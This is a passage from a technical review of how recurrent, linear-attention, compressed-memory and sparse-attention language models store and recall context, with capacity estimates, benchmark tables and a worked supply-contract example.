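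A forget gate reduces this leakage by shrinking the old state before each write, using a factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^{\top}.$$

The delta rule, which DeltaNet uses, adds only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for the new key:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t k_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}^{\top}k_t)^{\top}.$$

In the example, looking up the second key returns 3 before its pair is written. The correct value is 2, so with $\beta_t=1$ the layer subtracts the key once.

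| Rule | State after both pairs | First key returns (correct: 5) | Second key returns (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (6.2, 1.6) | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Forget gate, α = 0.5 | (3.7, 1.6) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (4.4, −0.8) | 4.4 | 2.0 |

The forget gate and the delta rule both preserve recent text more accurately than older text. The forget gate halves the old value's interference with the new one, but it also halves the old value itself. The delta rule leaves no error in the newest pair and a smaller error in the older one.

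None of these errors came from a lack of room, because plain addition would have stored both values perfectly in the same two numbers if the keys had been $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

### Why researchers blamed the size of the state

In 2024, most researchers attributed poor recall to the size of the state. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) trained six kinds of layer on associative recall and varied how much memory each one kept. Within each design, a larger state almost always gave better recall. They called the trade-off between memory and recall fundamental and proved that the state must grow in proportion to the input, much as in the copying bound.

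Language models showed the same weakness. Mamba predicted text nearly as well as a transformer trained on the same text, with a perplexity of 7.48 compared with 7.26. Both models had about 1.3 billion parameters. But Mamba scored 12.9% at extracting facts from documents, while the transformer scored 73.2%. Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one of the numbers. Transformers from the Pythia family did far better than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models had lower perplexity.

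A lack of room doesn't explain all of the results. Arora and colleagues found that designs with equally large states differed widely in recall. Their design, Based, combines linear attention with exact attention over a window of about 64 tokens, and it recalled more than Mamba at the same state size.

Jelassi and colleagues also trained models from scratch to copy strings of up to 300 random letters, and the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent model. A string of 300 random letters holds only 300 × log₂ 26 ≈ 1,410 bits, which would fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits each. The recurrent models had far more room, so something else must have slowed their learning. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that a model with enough room for its context may still not learn to use it.

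### How much a trained layer can hold

In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) measured how much a model's state can hold when the model trains only on recall. They tested associative recall with several lookups per text and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values.

With a state of 1,024 numbers, models could return about 32 values. This count grew in proportion to the size of the state, so a state of $S$ entries holds about $S/32$ pairs. Recall changed little when Lindqvist and Orvieto fixed the size of the state and varied the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million, or the number of heads from 1 to 16. Accuracy fell gradually as the list grew, as one would expect from interference, and the state never suddenly became full.

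The ratio can be converted to bits. Each value is one of 4,096 tokens and takes 12 bits, which gives

$$\frac{12\text{ bits}}{32\text{ entries}}\approx 0.38\text{ bits per entry}.$$

With a vocabulary of 32,768, a value takes 14 bits and each pair needs about 36 entries, so the state stores about 0.39 bits per entry. The total amount of information the state can hold therefore seems nearly constant, and fewer pairs fit when each value takes more bits. Models usually store an entry with 16 or 32 bits of precision, so these layers use between 1% and 2.5% of their nominal capacity. The vectors that Kuratov and colleagues searched for used about 7%.

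Lindqvist and Orvieto used the second ratio to predict that one layer of their language models, with a state of 131,072 entries, could return about 3,600 pairs. They tested this by training single layers on gradually longer lists. Given 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token text, a DeltaNet layer returned 3,442 and a plain linear-attention layer returned 3,018. Both counts are large for one layer, but 131,072 entries of 16 bits could in principle hold about 150,000 such values.

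Layers with states of the same size don't always use them equally well, even after training on the task. When single layers had to copy 4,096 random tokens, plain linear attention got 91% of them right, while Kimi Delta Attention, which combines the delta rule with forget gates, got 49%. Its forget gates act separately on each component of the key, and training left 44% of these components with a half-life of less than one token, so they lost nearly everything almost as soon as the layer wrote it.

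### Recall as a hash table

Interference also explains why capacity grows in proportion to the size of the state. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, took small trained models apart and compared the state to a hash table, a common way of storing data in which a formula converts each key into a place to store its value. A simplified Mamba layer works as follows:

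1. A short convolution, which mixes each token with the one before it, joins each value to its key.
2. Learned linear maps shrink the key to $N$ numbers and the value to $D$ numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a large set of perpendicular vectors can be squeezed into far fewer dimensions and remain nearly perpendicular.
3. The layer adds the product of the shrunken key and value to a state of $N\times D$ numbers.
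4. When the key comes up again, the layer shrinks it in the same way and multiplies the state by it, which returns the value plus a little noise from every other pair.

Koren and colleagues projected a trained model's state back onto the vocabulary and recovered the original table of keys and values. Recall failed completely when they removed the convolution.

The noise from different pairs partly cancels out, so for $F$ stored facts it grows only with $\sqrt F$. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a single question, the probability of a right answer is approximately

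$$p\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F}}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $x$. For 8,192 tokens, the formula gives an even chance of success with 18 state entries per fact and a 98% chance with 39. The figure of 32 that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured falls between the two, although they tested other architectures and asked about many keys in each text.

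The formula implies that the state must grow with the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size, as in Zhou's limit for associative recall.

Koren and colleagues derived the formula for a simplified Mamba without gates. The full model followed the same curve, but only after they adjusted a constant to fit the data. They report the best of several training runs at each size because they wanted to know whether a solution exists rather than how often training finds it.

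### What ordinary training teaches

Training on ordinary text often doesn't teach a recurrent model to use its memory well. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five language models of about 340 million parameters, four with linear-attention layers and one transformer, on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then compared the models' loss on tokens that could be predicted by recall, meaning the second token of a rare pair that had already occurred in the same text. On these tokens, the linear models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On all other tokens, the difference was at most 0.04 nats.

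The linear models trailed the transformer most, by 0.52 to 0.85 nats, when a rare token came up again after the same preceding token, at least 512 tokens after its first mention. At a gap of 0.85 nats, the transformer typically gives the right token more than twice the probability that the linear model does.

These models had plenty of room, because they read at most 4,096 tokens at a time and any one of each model's 20 layers could have learned to return thousands of pairs.

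A copying test shows the difference more directly. A DeltaNet language model read a 4,096-token passage twice, and the second time it predicted each token from the correct tokens before it. It got about 50% right, hardly better than when it had not seen the passage before. After further training on copying, it got 99.8% right with a state of the same size. Training on longer passages brought it to 98% at 16,384 tokens. But the first round of copy training lowered its accuracy on new passages from 49% to 22%, so copying had partly replaced ordinary prediction.

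Ordinary training teaches so little recall partly because recall seldom helps. Only 1.7% of the tokens in the web pages met the definition above. This can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer learned to copy from the same pages. Lindqvist and Orvieto point to earlier work suggesting that linear attention favours recent text and spreads its weight over too many tokens, which would make recall harder to learn.

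They made two changes to the last fifth of training to reward recall more often:

- **Sentence repetition** copies passages of about 64 tokens to a later place in the same text. This raises the share of recall tokens from 1.7% to 2.9%.
- **Loss reweighting** compares the probability of each token given the full text with its probability given a window of at most 512 tokens. If the full text makes the right token at least 2.7 times as likely, the token counts for more in training, in proportion to the improvement and up to five times as much. A token whose probability rises from 10% to 40% would count four times.

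Together, the changes raised the linear models' average accuracy by 18.5 points on extracting facts from documents and by 5.2 points on answering questions. On distant recall tokens, the models matched a transformer trained in the ordinary way. The state size and the amount of training did not change, but perplexity rose by 2.0.

But the transformer also improved with the same treatment. On document extraction, the model with Kimi Delta Attention went from 21.0% to 39.1% and the transformer from 52.1% to 65.4%, so the gap shrank only from 31 points to 26. The gap shrank more, from 42 points to 23, when the prompt repeated the exact four words that preceded the answer in the document. Using both changes throughout training, instead of only at the end, brought the Kimi Delta Attention model to 48.9% with the ordinary prompt.

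Better recall of single tokens also doesn't guarantee a complete answer. On planted facts from the RULER benchmark, the model trained with both changes throughout correctly predicted 98% of answer tokens when it was given the correct preceding tokens. When it had to write whole answers, in a slightly wider set of tests, it got about 66% right.

### Too much room to learn forgetting

A larger state can make recall worse. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether Mamba-2 models trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens could find a five-digit number in a long text. All but the smallest were nearly perfect up to the training length, but beyond 16,000 tokens they did poorly or failed completely, even when the number was close to the end.

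The models had not learned to forget old text, so it interfered with everything, including recent text. In one layer, three of the first eight heads still kept more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. If the state had only been too small, the models would have lost old text but kept recent text.

The models had little need to forget during training, because their states were large relative to the text. The 780-million-parameter version has a state of 19.3 million numbers. At the 3.72 bits per token that Kim measured for books, 8,192 tokens contain about 30,500 bits, so the state has more than 600 numbers per bit. Consistent with this, a smaller model trained on 512-token texts forgot old text at first but gradually stopped doing so. As training continued, it got better at retrieving from short texts and worse at retrieving from longer ones.

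Chen and colleagues partly repaired a trained model by weakening its memory. They multiplied the retention factor by 0.9999 at every token, which alone reduces a token's contribution to 44% after 8,192 tokens and to 4% after 32,768. They also wrote new tokens at 75% of normal strength. These changes improved the model's predictions on long texts but worsened them on short ones.

Models learned to forget only when the training texts exceeded a certain length, which grew in proportion to the size of the state. Developers who enlarge a state may therefore also have to train on longer texts. After training on long enough texts, a model with 370 million parameters almost always found the five-digit number in 256,000 tokens. This is compatible with the proofs about fixed-size states, because the surrounding text was repetitive and the number takes only 17 bits to store.

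### When the question comes first

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, tested models on a task that needs almost no room in memory. The prompt contains a person's name and an instruction to remember that person's number, followed by a phone book. Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model from Nvidia, trained on 3 trillion tokens. Its accuracy fell steadily as the phone book grew to 200 entries. According to the paper, tests in 2024 had already shown that Mamba did much worse than transformers when the question came first.

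Yarden and colleagues then wrote the word "target" in front of the entry the model needed. This added at most two tokens to the prompt but more than doubled the model's accuracy on long lists.

The difference comes from Mamba's gate. In each layer, the state $h$ changes as follows:

$$h_t=e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1}+\Delta_t B_t x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input for the current token, $B_t$ acts as a key, and $A$ is negative. The gate $\Delta_t$ controls both forgetting and writing. A large value clears much of the old state and writes the current token strongly, while a value near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. An ideal gate would be large for the ten digits of the wanted number and near zero for every other entry.

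To test whether the gates caused the failures, Yarden and colleagues ran the same phone book of 150 entries with and without the flag. When they copied the gate values for the ten digits from the flagged run into the unflagged one, accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Copying them the other way lowered accuracy to the unflagged level. Multiplying those gate values by a constant could also push accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

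The gates go wrong because each layer computes $\Delta_t$ only from its input for the current token, and in the lowest layers that input contains little information about earlier tokens. The vector for a digit, for example, starts as little more than the digit itself. Whether the digit belongs to the right person depends on a name that the model read hundreds of tokens earlier, and the vector gains this information gradually, as successive layers mix in material from their states.

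Yarden and colleagues tracked this with probes, small classifiers trained to tell the wanted digits from the others using the model's internal numbers. The probes succeeded after one or two layers with the flag but needed nearly ten without it, and in that case the gates didn't show the difference until several layers later.

That is too late for many of the layers that matter. Yarden and colleagues corrected the gates in the first layer, then in the first two, and so on, and found that most of the improvement came from the early and middle layers. The first of these layers process the digits before their gates can single them out, so they write the digits no more strongly than any other entry. A layer processes each token only once, so when a higher layer has the information, the lower layers can't go back and strengthen what they stored. The flag puts the information right beside the digits,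 so it reaches their vectors almost immediately.

Multiplying the gates requires knowing where the answer is, so it is a way to diagnose the problem rather than fix it. It also strengthens the wanted number relative to all the others, which would help in a crowded state too. But the state is crowded in this test only because the model has stored 149 numbers it was not asked for.

Even the whole book should fit in one layer's state. Its 150 numbers take about 5,000 bits. Each of the model's 56 layers has 1,048,576 state entries, so at 0.38 bits per entry, one layer could hold about 400,000 bits. The 0.38 figure comes from smaller layers trained only on recall, but the estimate is 80 times what the book needs.

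The evidence comes from an artificial task and two Mamba-2 models. The second model, a 7.3-billion-parameter model for writing code, showed the same pattern as the first. Yarden and colleagues suggest that the cause could be training that rewards attention to nearby text, or the design of the gate, which could be changed to take more than the current token as input.

### When each limit applies

A rough way to tell lack of room from poor use of it is to compare the capacity of 0.38 bits per state entry with the amount of unpredictable content that later questions might ask about. One layer of the language models that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained has room for about 50,000 bits, or 1,500 ten-digit phone numbers. Koren and colleagues found that each added layer of a simplified Mamba adds the same amount of capacity. If the same is true of linear attention, all 20 layers together could hold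 about a million bits, or 30,000 phone numbers.

If the phone book exceeds the state's estimated capacity and the question comes at the end, the model will get some answers wrong however well it is trained, unless someone finds a way to store more bits in each entry of the state. If the phone book is much smaller than that, a wrong answer points to poor use of the state. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the state holds nothing else and that the model has trained only on recall.

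The supply contract contains about 149,000 bits, well within the million-bit estimate. A recurrent model of this size could still lose clause 31, because nothing marks the clause as important when the model reads it, and ordinary training gives the model little practice at keeping such details. Training that rewards recall should help, though it would make general prediction somewhat worse. Adding a few attention layers, as in hybrid models, would also help, but the model would then need a cache that grows with the input.

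Lack of room becomes the main problem with much longer inputs. By the same estimate, the states of Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 22 million bits, or roughly 6 million tokens of ordinary text, but its accuracy declines on phone books of fewer than 200 entries.

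## What learned memory vectors keep and lose

A recurrent layer stores each token as it arrives, often before it is clear whether that token matters. An encoder that produces memory vectors can read a whole block of text before setting the vector for that block. Even so, memory vectors often lose exact details, and the model sometimes recalls a different detail from the one in the text.

### How a passage becomes vectors

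Much of the later work builds on systems from 2023. Gist tokens compress a prompt into a few learned vectors. AutoCompressor adds learned summary tokens to a passage, and the language model itself turns them into vectors. ICAE (in-context autoencoder) uses a lightly retrained copy of a language model to produce the vectors and an unchanged copy to read them.

The compressor that Li and colleagues built has a separate, smaller encoder. It works as follows:

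1. The encoder reads the text in windows of 1,024 tokens and produces one vector $h_j$ for every token, based on that token and the ones before it in the window.
2. The system averages the vectors of every $N$ neighbouring tokens, where $N$ is 4, 8 or 16:
$$z_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=(k-1)N+1}^{kN} h_j.$$
3. A small network called an adapter converts each average to the length of the decoder's own token vectors, so that the decoder can read it in place of the text.

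Compression works much better when the encoder also sees the surrounding text. In one comparison at a compression ratio of 16, an encoder that saw only the 16 tokens of a single block scored 25% on the RULER benchmark, while one that read 256 tokens at a time scored 58%.

Training can reward two things. Reconstruction rewards the decoder for writing out the compressed passage $x$, and continuation rewards it for predicting the text $y$ that comes next. With $Z$ for the vectors, the combined loss is

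$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid x_{<t},Z)\;-\;\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},Z).$$

Li and colleagues tried each objective alone in early experiments. After training only on reconstruction, the model could recite a text almost perfectly but could do nothing else with it, much as Tarasov and colleagues found with crammed vectors. After training only on continuation, it could reason and write from the vectors but often got exact strings wrong. This makes sense, because a model can usually continue a text without knowing details such as an account number on the previous page.

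They therefore mixed the two, with reconstruction making up about 17% of the main training data. They trained the adapter first, then the encoder, and finally the decoder as well. Versions that left the decoder unchanged did much worse.

### How much the best compressor keeps

The table compares the compressor with the original 4-billion-parameter model, which reads the full text. LongHealth asks multiple-choice questions about patient records. GSM8K consists of short school mathematics problems, which Li and colleagues compressed in full.

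| Test (score out of 100) | Full text | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 94.5 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 77.0 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 93.5 | 90.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| LongBench, English and code | 45.3 | 45.6 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| LongHealth | 76.8 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.3 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 81.3 |

At a ratio of 4, the compressor stayed within about four points of the full text on all of these, though it lost nearly seven on LongBench's Chinese tasks. At a ratio of 16, it beat every cache-compression method in the comparison on RULER, but several of them did better on LongHealth.

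The RULER averages hide large differences between tasks. With 16,000-token texts and a ratio of 16, the scores on four of them were:

- **A seven-digit number hidden in essays:** 90%, compared with 100% from the full text.
- **A random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits hidden in essays:** 59%, compared with nearly 100%.
- **One such identifier in a text made up entirely of them:** 34%, compared with nearly 100%.
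- **The most common words in a long list:** 22%, compared with 88%.

As with recurrent models, the cause is more likely to be training that didn't teach the model to use the room it had than a lack of room. A seven-digit number takes 23 bits and an identifier about 122, whereas Kuratov and colleagues stored some 4,870 bits in a single vector by searching for the right one. Their vector belonged to a larger model, but an identifier should fit easily even if one vector had to hold all of it.

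The same pattern appears in ordinary documents. At a ratio of 16, LongBench scores fell only from 30.6 to 29.0 for summarising government reports, but from 62.4 to 37.8 and from 60.3 to 37.5 on two code-completion tasks. Code usually has to repeat names exactly, whereas a summary can be good without any particular name from the source.

A small part of the loss comes from retraining the decoder. The decoder trained for a compression ratio of 16 scored 89.1 on the 16,000-token RULER texts when it read them uncompressed, 4.4 points below the original model. With compressed text, the total loss was 26.5 points.

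Li and colleagues also used the encoder on the model's own reasoning. Whenever the reasoning reached 768 tokens, the system compressed the oldest 512 into 32 vectors and kept the latest 256 as text. On the 5,000 problems of the MATH test, accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 92.5% without compression. Compressed runs held at most 4,135 tokens and vectors at a time, while the longest uncompressed runs reached the 32,768-token limit.

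Accuracy fell by only two percentage points, but wrong answers rose by about a quarter, from 377 to 474. The task is also easier for the compressor than RULER is, because the problem itself stayed uncompressed and a model working through a calculation can restate an important result before its first mention is compressed.

Letting the agent described earlier reopen any 1,024-token segment of the original text nearly eliminated the losses on retrieval. With 16,000-token inputs compressed at a ratio of 16, its average score on eight retrieval tasks of 50 questions each rose from 70% to 95%. On the task with a text full of identifiers, its score rose from 26% to 86%.

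But the agent could make enough requests to open every segment (up to 16 when the text was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens long, and up to 32 when it was 16,000). The experiment therefore shows that having the original text repairs the loss, but not that the vectors contain enough information to find the right segment.

### Why earlier gist models missed distant text

Older gist models lost much more, even at a compression ratio of 4. *UniGist* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. On synthetic retrieval tasks, the model scored 99.3 with its full cache, 23.2 with AutoCompressor's method and 61.8 with Activation Beacon, a more recent gist method.

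These methods divide a text into chunks during training. The model can attend to the original tokens of the current chunk, but only to the gist tokens of earlier chunks. Deng and colleagues found that a trained model of this kind attended mostly to the current chunk, even when the answer was in an earlier one. Its predictions were worst at the start of each chunk and became almost as good as those of a model with full attention towards the end.

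The likely reason is that, during training, the model can usually predict a token near the end of a chunk from the original text just before it. Only the first few tokens of a chunk have to depend on the gists, so training does little to teach the model to store useful information in them or read it back.

UniGist removes the chunks from training. It inserts one gist token after every few tokens of text, and for each token $z_t$ it allows attention only to

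$$\mathcal{A}(z_t)=(S\cup G\cup W_t)\cap\{z_j: j\le t\}.$$

$S$ is a fixed set of starting tokens, which keep attention stable, $G$ is the set of all gists, and $W_t$ is a short window of recent text, about 128 tokens in the main experiments. Every token can now use the same small amount of original text and must get everything older from the gists. The synthetic retrieval score rose to 91.3. UniGist averaged 60.4 over all six kinds of task, compared with 61.4 for a full-attention model with the same additional training.

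This suggests that the boundaries do less harm than a training method that lets the model work without using its gists. Li and colleagues' encoder also reads each window separately, and they found no consistent benefit from overlapping neighbouring windows.

### When a larger compressor is less faithful

*When Less is More* reports that larger encoders produce worse vectors. It calls this the size-fidelity paradox, since larger models are better at most language tasks. The researchers trained nine encoders, five from the Qwen3 family with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four from the Llama 3.2 family with 1 to 90 billion. Each encoder turned 256-token pieces of web text into 64, 16 or 4 vectors, for compression ratios of 4, 16 and 64. In all the main tests, the same Llama decoder with 8 billion parameters read the vectors, and its weights never changed.

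The researchers measured how closely the reconstructed text matched the original, using BLEU, a score based on matching runs of one to four words. They also ran two tests of whether the meaning had survived:

- **Altered facts.** The passages contained deliberate errors, such as a statement that Einstein was born in France. The model had to choose the answer given in the passage over answers that were true or plausible in the real world. There were 1,954 passages, each with one question.
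- **Exact relations.** Another model wrote 20 questions about each of 1,047 passages, asking, for example, who did what to whom, what a pronoun referred to, or which exception applied. Where a question had an answer, the answer was an exact phrase from the passage.

At a ratio of 16, the results were as follows:

| Compressor | BLEU | Altered facts | Exact relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.83 | 82% | 80% |
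| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 67% | 66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 78% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 82% | 83% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.85 | 70% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.86 | 65% | 60% |

Compressor size made little difference up to 8 billion parameters, except that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse on exact relations. The three largest compressors did much worse on both tests, although their BLEU scores were about as good as any. They also did worse than mid-sized models at compression ratios of 4 and 64.

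The paper divides the errors into two types. In knowledge overwriting, a familiar fact replaces the one in the source. The largest Llama compressor reconstructed a passage about the blue-banded bee as one about the honey bee. The paper also gives the example of a white strawberry that becomes red. In semantic drift, the words are mostly right but the relations between them change. In the original bee passage, the bee shakes pollen loose from flowers, but in the reconstruction the flower shakes pollen onto the bee. In another example, "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becomes a statement that Thorin is funny and the dwarves are not.

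Smaller compressors also lost a good deal. For questions about scientific papers, the researchers compressed the text at a ratio of 4, had the decoder reconstruct it, and gave the reconstruction to a model. The model scored 46.2 with the original text, 13.3 with no text, 28.9 with the 0.6-billion-parameter compressor, and 23.9 with the 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller compressor therefore preserved about half the benefit of having the paper.

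One reason to be careful with the paradox is that the test of exact relations requires the original words, so it can count a harmless paraphrase as an error. The test of altered facts doesn't have this weakness, so it is the better evidence.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. At a ratio of 4, the largest Qwen compressor reproduced web text almost word for word, with a BLEU score of 0.97. Yet its accuracy on exact relations in web passages was only 60%, while the 4-billion-parameter model reached 87% with a lower BLEU score. If the answers are phrases from the source, a nearly perfect copy should contain most of them. The researchers removed passages that all five Qwen compressors handled well, so the questions came from harder text, but it is unclear whether that could explain such a large gap.

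The models in the comparison also differ in more than size. The two largest Llama models were built to process images, and the researchers removed the parts that do so. They trained every compressor with the same learning rate, although developers usually choose lower rates for larger models.

A mismatch with the smaller decoder doesn't seem to be the cause. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen compressor, paired with a decoder of the same size, reconstructed text better than a 4-billion-parameter compressor and decoder, but it still scored lower on all four measures of facts and relations. With training on scientific abstracts instead of web text, the 4-billion-parameter compressor scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter one on every test of meaning, but both scored higher than the smallest.

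Li and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea that a larger encoder captures the meaning of a text better and its exact details worse. They trained the decoder together with the encoder. At a compression ratio of 16, replacing their 0.6-billion-parameter encoder with one of 4 billion lowered the RULER score on 4,000-token texts from 75.1 to 71.3, but raised the LongHealth score from 67.5 to 69.8 and the GSM8K score from 81.1 to 83.2. The larger encoder trained for slightly fewer steps, and these may be single runs, so the differences could be partly chance.

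To explain the paradox, *When Less is More* measures how many independent directions the vectors use. If $p_i$ is the $i$-th direction's share of the total variation, measured by singular values, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

One measure of how many directions the vectors vary in equals 100 if they vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in any other. It rose from 857 for the smallest Qwen compressor to 1,169 for the largest. The paper interprets this to mean that larger compressors place a passage within a broader range of related meanings, which makes the decoder more likely to replace an unusual fact with a familiar one. The decoder's next-word predictions were also less certain when it read vectors from larger compressors.

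An experiment gives this explanation limited support. Removing the weakest directions from the vectors of the 8-billion-parameter compressor raised accuracy on one set of altered facts from 89.3% to 91.0%, but removing more directions lowered it to 78.0%. The paper presents these measurements as diagnostic, not as a full causal account.

### Why a wrong detail is harder to notice than a gap

If a system deletes clause 31 of a supply contract but keeps the other clauses as text, a careful reader can tell from the numbering that one is missing. A model working from memory vectors might instead produce a clause 31 that bars cancellation for the first ninety days, when the original bars it for the first year. The clause number, legal style and subject would all be correct, so nothing in the text would suggest an error. Asking the model to quote the clause wouldn't reveal the error, because the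 quotation would come from the same vectors.

Knowledge overwriting makes this worse because it replaces unusual details with typical ones, so the reconstructed contract still looks normal to a reader. Checking it against outside sources can also miss the error. If a passage says that Einstein was born in France and the reconstruction says Germany, a fact-checker will confirm the reconstruction even though it misreports the passage. In a contract, the unusual terms are often the ones the parties negotiated, so errors in them are especially likely to matter.

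The decoder's uncertainty might help flag errors. In *When Less is More*, compressors with higher average decoder uncertainty also had more errors in relations, but these averages don't show that the decoder is unsure at the particular word it gets wrong.

Checking against the original text is more dependable. A system that still has the text can decode its vectors, compare the result with the original word by word, and keep ordinary tokens for any passage that doesn't match. This would catch a changed clause before anyone relied on it, but it would not guarantee that the model answers well from the vectors that pass.

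## Whether the losses reach multi-step reasoning in large models

Most of the tests described so far require a model to retrieve one detail at a time. Reasoning about a contract or a code base often requires using several details in sequence, so a model that scores well on single lookups may still get the answer wrong. The best evidence comes from AI companies that have built large models with smaller memories, and they have reached different conclusions.

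### How small losses add up along a chain

Whether the buyer in the supply contract can cancel on 1 March depends on three passages besides the notice period in clause 4 and the first-year ban in clause 31. One clause starts the first year on the delivery date, a schedule sets delivery thirty days after the buyer approves a sample, and a letter in an appendix gives the approval date. The letter's relevance becomes clear only once the model has read the schedule.

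In a typical recall test, such as a phone book lookup, the question names the item to return. The question here mentions neither the sample nor the letter, so knowing it in advance helps less. A model that reads the contract with this question in mind might keep clause 31, but a letter about a sample would probably still look irrelevant.

If the model finds each passage with probability 0.95, and the five lookups succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding all of them is

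$$0.95^5\approx 0.77.$$

If an answer depends on five lookups and a model has an independent 5% chance of getting each one wrong, it will make at least one error about 23% of the time. To get all five right 95% of the time, it would need about 99% accuracy on each lookup.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that one miss ruins the answer and that the model makes no other mistakes. If no document had more than one miss, the success rate would be slightly lower, at 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 75%. If the misses always occurred together, perhaps because the model failed at every step on 5% of documents, it would be 95%. A model may also detect a miss and retrieve the information on a second attempt, if its state still contains it. But a recall score of 95% on conspicuous planted facts may overestimate recall of ordinary clauses in a contract.

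A model that writes out its reasoning can use each result to form the query for the next lookup, but a model that answers directly has to follow the whole chain of lookups in one pass through its layers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies direct answering with a task that has $L$ lookup tables, where the result from each table determines which entry to read in the next. The tables appear in reverse order, so a recurrent layer reads the final table in the chain before the earlier lookups have determined which entry is needed.

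They prove that a small network with $L+1$ full-attention layers can solve the task, while one with $L-1$ such layers can't, even if $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers follow each of them. For two tables, three full-attention layers are enough, but one full-attention layer followed by 4,096 linear layers is not.

The proof applies only to extremely narrow networks. For a text of $n$ tokens and a task with $L$ tables, the number of heads times the size of each head times the bits per number must be at most $n^{2^{-4L-2}}$. With two tables and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.01, so the theorem doesn't constrain real models at realistic lengths. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical and say its practical implications need testing. They also cite a proof that a small single-layer transformer can solve it by writing out the steps.

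### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, found signs of such a loss in practice. Its Text-01 model, released in January 2025, had seven layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention. According to MiniMax (2025), this kind of hybrid looked as good as full attention on MMLU, MATH, LongBench and BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), the benchmarks developers relied on at the time. But at a larger scale, the model showed clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, which requires linking several facts.

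The developers built a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. They didn't know whether success on that test would still predict performance on real tasks in a larger model, and finding out would have taken a great deal of computation. In October 2025, MiniMax released M2, a 230-billion-parameter model that used full attention in all 62 layers.

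Engineering problems also influenced the decision. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding when its state used low-precision numbers, and the available software was less mature. MiniMax describes the reasoning deficit without giving scores, so the size of the deficit is unknown.

The company's later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), does give numbers, but for a different kind of hybrid, in which some layers attend only to a sliding window of recent text. These layers drop older keys and values, whereas linear layers blend them into a fixed-size state.

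| Test, before instruction training | Full attention | Windowed hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several planted facts, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several planted facts, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, most common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation into English, using a reference text | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translation from English, using a reference text | 44.8 | 27.2 |

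The hybrid shows no loss on the short questions in MMLU and MATH. If the scores for retrieving planted facts at 128,000 tokens were success rates for single lookups, a chain of five lookups would succeed about 95% of the time with full attention and 70% with the hybrid, so the gap would grow from 6 points to about 25.

None of these tests is dedicated to multi-hop reasoning, although windowed hybrids also did worse at it, according to the report. Translation, where the loss is large, comes closest because the model has to combine vocabulary and grammar from a reference text in its context.

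Results after instruction training were mixed. The hybrid's score fell from 54.7 to 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified, where a model fixes real software bugs, and from 32.5 to 21.0 on simulated customer service for a telecom company. But it rose from 62.3 to 67.5 on a retail version of the customer service benchmark.

The windowed hybrids also started as full-attention models, which MiniMax converted with further training. MiniMax suggests that attention heads that find and copy earlier text form early in training and are hard to change later. Models trained with windowed attention from the start might therefore lose less.

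### Reading less without keeping less

MiniMax moved away from full attention again in 2026, this time with a design that keeps the whole cache. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, describe the method used in its M3 model:

1. Each layer stores the keys and values of every token and divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens.
2. A small index network scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current query. A block's score is the highest score of any token in it.
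3. Each group of attention heads selects 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token.
4. The layer runs ordinary attention over the original keys and values in those blocks.

Each group reads at most 2,048 tokens per query, about 0.2% of a million-token text. To learn which blocks to select, the index network is trained to match the attention weights in the main part of the layer.

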